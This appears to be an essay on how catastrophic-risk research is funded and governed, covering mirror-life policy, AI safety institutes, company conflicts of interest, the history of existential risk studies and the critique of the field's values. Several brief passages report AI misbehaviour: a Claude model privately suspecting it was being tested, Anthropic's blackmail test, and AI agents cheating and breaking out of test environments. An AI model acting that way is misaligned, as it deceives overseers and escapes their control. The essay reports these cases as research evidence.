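Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose but could also help somebody cause harm. In 2011 two teams with US government funding reported that they had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The researchers wanted to learn whether the virus could start a human pandemic, but critics feared they had shown how to start one. In January 2012 flu scientists announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted about a year. American officials then wrote a series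 of policies on dual-use research. The latest was due to take effect in May 2025, as Kuiken (2025) explains in *Mirror Life*, a briefing for the US Congress. That same month President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy.

Rules impose only a weak duty when each administration rewrites them. These rules are also based mostly on known germs, or on experiments that make a known germ worse, so they are poorly suited to an organism that nobody has made yet.

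Biologists have well-tested methods for keeping germs inside a laboratory but are only beginning to agree on how to rate new dangers. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience recently reviewed more than 1,100 AI tools for biology from 76 countries, examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and rated 13 as high priorities for safeguards. Many of the riskiest were fully open source, so their makers can no longer control who uses them.

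### The official response to the warning about mirror bacteria

Public funders supported work on mirror life only a few years before scientists warned against it. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave nearly $4 million to teams at Yale and the University of California, San Diego, to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Chinese and European funders supported related work. The grant applications went through ordinary review.

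After the warning of December 2024, eleven of its authors became advisers to a new non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. At the fund's request, the National Academies held a two-day workshop in September 2025. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026), record individual speakers' views and contain no agreed findings. Speakers saw great benefits and few risks in mirror molecules but disagreed about living mirror cells. One thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk. Andy Ellington ranks mirror life low among possible dangers, but he suggested that researchers perhaps should not make a mirror version of the ribosome, which builds a cell's proteins.

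So people who had already issued a warning were advising the organisation that paid to have it discussed. This does not seem to have decided the outcome, since the proceedings give the doubters plenty of space. But a workshop cannot replace a full Academies study, in which a committee has to agree on conclusions and defend them to reviewers.

Other bodies have gone further, but only in non-binding documents. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Scientists who met in 2025 to mark 50 years since Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The UN Secretary-General has had a Scientific Advisory Board since 2023, but it can only advise.

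Funders have more power. Ireland reports that several in the United States have refused to pay for work aimed at creating mirror life. Britain's main public funder, UKRI, only added mirror biology to the examples in its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium, and thought a ban on deliberately creating mirror life was a simple thing to ask for. Kuiken notes that a moratorium in one country could encourage scientists to move to another.

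Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe found that scientists and officials at first tended to think self-regulation would be enough. Many changed their minds after working through scenarios in which it failed. Zakaria also wants somebody to be responsible for watching for signs of progress towards a mirror cell. Fady's organisation, a small think tank, has run computer simulations which suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. A public health agency could easily pay for this kind of basic safety research.

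### AI, from a small charity to company laboratories

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first aimed to build superintelligent AI as soon as possible. Yudkowsky came to think that this would probably be disastrous, and the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, switched to safety research. For years it and a few other groups relied on donations and had little connection with mainstream computer science.

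Universities took up the subject later. Stuart Russell opened a centre for it at Berkeley in 2016, and by 2023 John Burden, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone could call their history of the field "From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline", in *The Era of Global Risk*, edited by Beard, Rees and colleagues. By then much of the research had moved into companies. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI safely, and some of its staff left to found Anthropic in 2021. The most capable models had become too expensive for universities to train, so researchers who wanted to study them joined the companies that could afford to train them.

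Company funding can disappear quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the following May, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Governments began to build their own expertise in November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and both Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes. The British institute grew out of a task force with £100 million of public money, and has since published software that anyone can use to run standard tests on a model. Both governments dropped "safety" from the names in 2025, when the British institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards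 and Innovation. Much of the institutes' early access to unreleased models depended on voluntary agreements with companies.

The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Countries nominate advisers, but the experts who write the report decide its content, and governments do not approve it line by line. This makes it much faster to produce than an IPCC assessment and prevents a few governments from holding it up, but it also means that governments have not committed themselves to its conclusions. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts who will report every year on non-military AI. The panel can summarise evidence but has no power to make companies disclose it.

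A few laws now create duties for AI developers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI's abilities that would go further if enforced. In the preface to *The Era of Global Risk*, the astronomer Martin Rees asks how much sovereignty nations might have to give up to new organisations modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors of AI would have no way to measure a model's safety as reliably as that agency's inspectors can weigh uranium.

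### Who pays, and who holds the data

Taxpayers fund most climate research, and anyone can download the main temperature records and model results. This mattered in the case of the oil company Exxon. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023 that Exxon's scientists had made mostly accurate forecasts of global warming from the late 1970s onwards, while the company publicly cast doubt on the science. Exxon could keep quiet about its own scientists' findings, but it could not keep the world from finding out, because university and government scientists were reaching the same results with public data.

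Public agencies fund much of the research in biology, but DNA suppliers keep their customers' orders private, and governments keep some findings secret so that nobody can use them to make a weapon.

AI companies hold almost everything that matters for research on AI risk, including the models, training data, unreleased test results and incident records. They also employ many of the people who judge whether their products are safe, and often pay them partly in shares, so a safety researcher who finds a reason to delay a release may lose money.

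Medical research provides some evidence of how much such interests matter. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices in 2017 and found that those funded by the manufacturer were about 27% more likely to report favourable results than those with other funding. This could happen without dishonesty by the researchers, because a company can compare its product with a weak one or decide which questions to ask. AI companies have the same freedom, and at least one has tried to influence what former employees could reveal. In May 2024 OpenAI admitted that its exit documents had allowed it to cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise it. The company said it had never used this power, and it removed the provision.

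Commercial interests could bias AI research toward either reassurance or alarm. A reassuring result helps sell a product, but an alarming one can make the product look powerful or support rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Donors have interests too. Open Philanthropy, long the largest charitable funder of AI safety research, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board.

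Defenders of company research reply that safety work needs access to the models. Researchers needed access to a Claude model's internals before its release to find that it sometimes suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Outsiders can do similar work on models that anyone can download, but not on the strongest ones. Companies also have a good reason to restrict access, since a thief who copied a model could remove its safeguards. And they publish embarrassing findings, as Anthropic did with its blackmail test.

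The need for access is a good reason for some safety researchers to work inside companies, but not for letting the company decide which results the public sees. Drug makers run most trials of their own products, but they must give regulators the data, and regulators can inspect the sites. METR's study of Anthropic shows that outsiders can get inside an AI company too, although Anthropic chose what to redact. The published results of company researchers are therefore better evidence of danger than of safety, because a test that finds dangerous behaviour shows at least that it can occur, whereas the company may have left worrying tests out of a reassuring report. A government institute with the right to read the redacted passages, and to say publicly whether they change the conclusion, would remove much of that doubt without revealing the company's secrets.

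## The research field that studies the three threats together

Since the early 2000s, a small number of researchers have studied threats such as climate change, engineered organisms and superintelligent AI together, in a field now called existential risk studies. These subjects have little in common. For example, a climate scientist needs to know atmospheric physics, while a biologist who studies mirror bacteria needs to know immunology.

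The best reason for studying the three threats together is that the arguments about extinction all end with the same questions about who would be left, what they would eat and whether they could rebuild. Specialists know most about how each threat would begin and least about how the last survivors would die. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of studies on feeding people after a disaster that blocks sunlight, using leaves, microbes or food made by chemical synthesis. These methods would be useful after either a nuclear war or a huge eruption, but few weapons experts or volcanologists would have had reason to work on them.

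The threats also affect each other. Hunger and conflict caused by climate change might push governments into a reckless race to build AI, but climate scientists have no particular reason to study this, and few AI researchers know enough about climate to do so. Donors and governments also have to divide their money among the threats, whether or not anyone has compared them carefully.

The main drawback of studying the three threats together is a loss of depth. Anyone who covers every threat has to rely on specialists for most of what they write, as Ord did in *The Precipice*. Putting the threats on one list can also make them look more alike than they are. For example, a hidden store of food could save people from a failed harvest but would do little to protect them from a superintelligence that was trying to find them.

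### The institutes

The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding and lasted nineteen years. Its director was Nick Bostrom, who had defined existential risk in 2002. James Martin, a wealthy writer on technology, provided the initial funding, and in its early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Its first big project was on the ethics of enhancing human abilities, because the European Union would pay for it. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risk that brought together researchers from many disciplines. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's history of the institute.

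AI became the institute's main subject partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks in general, but the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). It was a bestseller, and much larger donations followed. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty.

Two similar organisations had started by then. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, in 2011. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, launched the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. They wrote in their founding statement that many scientists feared extinction-level dangers from new technology, and named AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and the possible extreme effects of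 climate change. They argued that the difficulty of assessing these dangers was itself a cause for concern. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, until then an administrator at the Oxford institute, became the centre's first executive director.

The Oxford institute had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2020 the philosophy faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring. As a result, much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. The only detailed explanation comes from the institute's side of the dispute. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and says it took 308 emails to get one small grant paid into the institute's account. He also admits that its members neglected university politics, misjudged how colleagues would receive their messages, and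 kept an informal structure for too long as the staff grew. Oxford's statement, quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers for an "important contribution".

The research continued after the closure, but the people who did it scattered. The institute's largest team, which studied the governance of AI, had already left in 2021 to become an independent centre. Other former members now work in AI companies, government agencies and charities, many of which deal with only one threat. In July 2025 Jehn and colleagues listed the Cambridge centre, Baum's institute and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which works on emergency food, among the few organisations explicitly devoted to global catastrophic risk.

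### An assessment for the American government

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. It required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the catastrophic and existential risks of the next 30 years, and to repeat the assessment every ten years. RAND carried out the first one and published it in 2024.

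According to Jehn and colleagues, the RAND assessment covers six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND stresses that governments need to prepare for them together. It counts natural and engineered pandemics as one hazard. Grouping them makes sense for planning hospitals and vaccine supplies, which would be useful in either case, but it makes it easy to overlook whether an engineered pathogen could do something that no natural disease has done.

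The Act matters because it makes named officials responsible for looking at several threats at once, whereas most government agencies deal with one kind of hazard. A ten-year interval, though reasonable for supervolcanoes, is far too long for AI, which has changed a great deal since RAND published its report. Many other governments leave such risks out of their national assessments. Part of the problem is that the charts officials use to rank dangers often have a top category broad enough to include both a bad flood season and the collapse of civilization.

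### Counting the papers

To find out how large the field had become, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, in July 2024. They found 3,437 documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk".

They then grouped the documents by the sources they cite, on the principle that two papers with many references in common are probably about the same subject. A reference that everybody cites is weak evidence of this, so it counts for less:

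link strength = sum of 1/c over all shared references

Here c is the number of documents in the collection that cite the reference. Suppose two papers both cite Bostrom's 2002 article, which 200 documents cite, and a study of volcanic ash, which four cite. The article adds 0.005 to the strength of the papers' link, and the ash study adds 0.25, or 50 times as much.

The researchers set aside about half of the documents because these shared too few references with the rest. They also removed groups in which "existential risk" meant something else, such as a threat to one patient's life. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters: foundations, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology.

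The field's output grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI is the most common subject, usually making up about a quarter of each year's total, with climate change a close second. Authors in the United States and Britain account for about 60% of publications. About three-quarters of the authors are men, as are all ten of the most prolific. No journal covers the whole field. *Futures* publishes work on its foundations and *AI & Society* publishes work on AI, so a researcher who reads only one will miss most of the rest.

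These figures measure how far two phrases have spread, not how much people know about each threat. The physical science volume of the IPCC's sixth assessment alone cites more than 14,000 papers, most of which never mention existential risk. Jehn and colleagues say their climate cluster mainly shows what existential risk researchers think about the climate, and much less what climate scientists think about catastrophe. The relevant work they list as missing includes "Climate Endgame" and a study by Jehn of growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, which is missing because it uses neither phrase. Much technical work on AI safety is also missing because researchers post it on internet forums instead of publishing it in journals.

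The search also picked up work of little relevance. Most papers in the pandemics cluster use "existential risk" loosely, to mean something very bad. Some relevant documents dropped out at the grouping stage, sometimes because the catalogue lacked their reference lists. Jehn and colleagues looked through these by hand and recovered several, including Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI.

Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although scientists have studied it since 1945. They had their own journals and vocabulary long before Bostrom coined the term "existential risk". By contrast, in an earlier search of the United Nations' digital library, 69% of the mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war and hardly any concerned the others. How a group ranks the threats may therefore depend a lot on when it formed and who joined it.

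### The critique of the field's values

The sharpest criticism came from two researchers inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Oxford institute and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre when they posted *Democratising Risk* in December 2021. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that few people share, which they trace to three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to become something better than human. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermism is the view that the best choices today are often those with the best effects on the far future.

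Together these beliefs can make a tiny change in the risk of extinction seem more important than anything else. Suppose that $1 billion would lower the risk by one in a million, an invented figure. The value of doing so depends on whose lives count:

| Lives that count | Number | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 8,000 | $125,000 |
| Also the next 100,000 years of people, each counted at 1% | 108 billion | 108,000 | about $9,300 |
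| Everyone who might yet live on Earth, counted in full | 10 million billion | 10 billion | 10 cents |

The second row assumes a steady population of eight billion and 80-year lifespans. The third uses a low estimate of the future population, quoted by Cremer and Kemp; estimates that include settling other planets are much higher. By the third row's calculation, a one-in-a-million change is worth more than the lives of everyone now alive. Cremer and Kemp fear that somebody could use such arithmetic to justify sacrificing living people, even though that would horrify most researchers in the field.

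Cremer and Kemp also point to the idea, in Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world", that everyone might have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones so that officials could stop anybody about to build a weapon of mass destruction. Bostrom was describing what safety might require if such weapons became easy to make, not recommending the tags for today. But the paper appeared in a policy journal and listed worldwide surveillance under its policy implications. Cremer and Kemp argue that governments often abuse emergency powers and that fear of extinction would be the strongest excuse yet for doing so. The history of nuclear weapons supports their argument, since the threat of sudden war led the United States to let one person order a nuclear attack.

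Another complaint is that the field treats new technology as unstoppable. Its writers often recommend developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, and Cremer and Kemp ask why this should be easier than a ban. They note that the same writers were willing to consider bans on risky biological research but seldom on advanced AI, and suspect this is because AI is central to the techno-utopian future. The observation was fair in 2021 but is less so now that Yudkowsky and Soares, who belong to the field's oldest tradition of AI research, want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

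### The critique of the field's funding

Most of the money came from a few technology fortunes. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, which a Facebook co-founder and his wife had created, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risk. Some of this work was unrelated to extinction. Elon Musk had given money to the Oxford institute and sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board.

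When the paper came out, Cremer (2021) wrote in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* that some senior researchers had tried to stop the paper's publication for fear of offending donors. ("EA" is effective altruism, the movement many of the donors belonged to.) Cremer did not know whether their fear was justified. Several grantmakers replied within days that it was not. One wrote that such criticism would not count against anybody's application, another denied that the researchers spoke for Open Philanthropy, and William MacAskill offered to find money for more critical work.

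Their replies were generous and probably sincere, but they do not solve the problem. Researchers who believe they will lose their grants if they criticize donors will keep quiet, whether or not that belief is correct. More donors would help more than promises from the existing ones. Depending on a few donors is also risky because their funding can disappear. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with a fund its founder had set up that year to support work on humanity's long-term future. Some researchers never received the grants they had been promised.

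Donors made the field's interest in AI grow much faster than it otherwise would have, but the interest already existed. Bostrom had worked on *Superintelligence* for five years before the largest donations arrived, and they came partly because of the book.

Open Philanthropy also funded the review by Jehn and colleagues, and Kemp was one of its nine authors. This is some evidence that a known critic could still get funding. The funding does not make the review's counts less reliable, because the data and code are public.

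### The call for democracy, and the replies

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to put policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens, who would hear evidence and deliberate before deciding which risks to accept. They also want people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs to join the field. They cite the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used models to show that a diverse group can solve some problems better than a group of the most able individuals.

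In those models, everyone agrees on what counts as a better solution and people differ only in how they search for it. The models therefore give a good reason to bring ecologists, immunologists and historians into the field, as the discovery of the danger from mirror bacteria showed. They give a weaker reason to expect an assembly to settle a dispute about values, because people in such a dispute disagree about which solution is better. The stronger case for assemblies is that everyone would bear the risk, so everyone should have a say in whether to take it. In *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues make the same proposal for assessments of catastrophic climate change.

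Critics on the forum where Cremer posted thought the paper attempted too much and often made claims without arguing for them. One complained that it ignored the case for developing protective technologies first, and asked how a democracy could represent people who have not been born. Cremer and Kemp have no full answer to this question, but their evidence that citizens' assemblies often favour strong action on climate change suggests that voters can care about the future.

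Others replied that people with much more ordinary values would reach similar conclusions. The table partly supports them. Even if only people alive today count, as in the first row, $125,000 per life is cheap, since American regulators often accept safety rules that cost millions of dollars per life saved. People can also want to prevent extinction without believing in transhumanism. But the reply works only if the money lowers the risk by one in a million. If the effect is a thousand times smaller, the cost per life is $125 million in the first row but only $100 in the third. The more speculative the benefit, the more the case for spending depends on the values that Cremer and Kemp dispute.

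The field has accepted part of the criticism. In May 2023 the Oxford and Cambridge centres held a workshop on the subject, and researchers who attended wrote a *Statement on pluralism in existential risk studies*, in which they acknowledged that the field does not yet have the variety of methods and perspectives it needs. Baum's institute, GCRI, published its own statement in support of pluralism. Ord and Kemp both signed a statement from the Cambridge centre, CSER, that attention to long-term threats "must not mean neglecting immediate and obvious social problems". Cremer and Kemp's paper criticising the field is now a chapter of one of the field's own textbooks, *An Anthology of Global Risk*. Finding new donors is harder than publishing statements, though, and Jehn and colleagues found that in 2024 most of the work still came from two countries.

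### Findings and priorities

The critique does not affect findings that somebody with different values would also reach from the same data. A person who cares nothing for future generations would still get the same warming from the High emissions scenario, the same conditions for mirror bacteria to spread, and the same upper limit on natural extinction risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated.

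This criticism applies more strongly to estimates that rest on judgement. Ord's estimate for AI includes the loss of humanity's potential, so someone with a different idea of that potential would be estimating a different risk. Cremer and Kemp therefore recommend studying the risk of extinction separately from which futures are good. This would make estimates easier to compare and take little extra work.

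Even if the two questions were separated, the answers would still partly depend on who gave them. In the 2022 tournament, the experts were far more likely than the superforecasters to have attended effective altruism meetings, and they gave much higher estimates. This does not show that the experts were wrong, since people may join the movement because they have noticed a real danger. But agreement among people who share friends, donors and reading lists is weaker evidence than agreement among people without those ties. The poorly made estimates that Beard, Rowe and Fox criticised are a fault in the findings regardless of anyone's values.

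Priorities also affect which findings exist. Cremer and Kemp argue that the field ranks AI above climate change partly because nobody can yet rule out the more speculative AI scenario. They write that a field looking for a single hazard able to kill everyone will "end up writing science fiction". The warning was reasonable, but AI agents have since cheated, broken out of test environments and attacked other systems, so researchers now have real behaviour to study. There is still little evidence about how a superintelligence would take power or why it would kill everyone.

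The neglect of ecological collapse and of people's vulnerability is harder to excuse. Few researchers in the field have looked for ways a damaged food web or a weak state could turn a survivable disaster into a fatal one, so the lack of evidence for these routes is a poor guide to how dangerous they are.

Citizens' assemblies could help to set priorities, but they could not replace this research. Members of the public greatly lowered their estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction after seeing the odds of some rare events. People who had weeks to hear evidence would no doubt answer more carefully. Even so, an assembly is much better placed to judge how much risk people should accept than to estimate how large the risk is.
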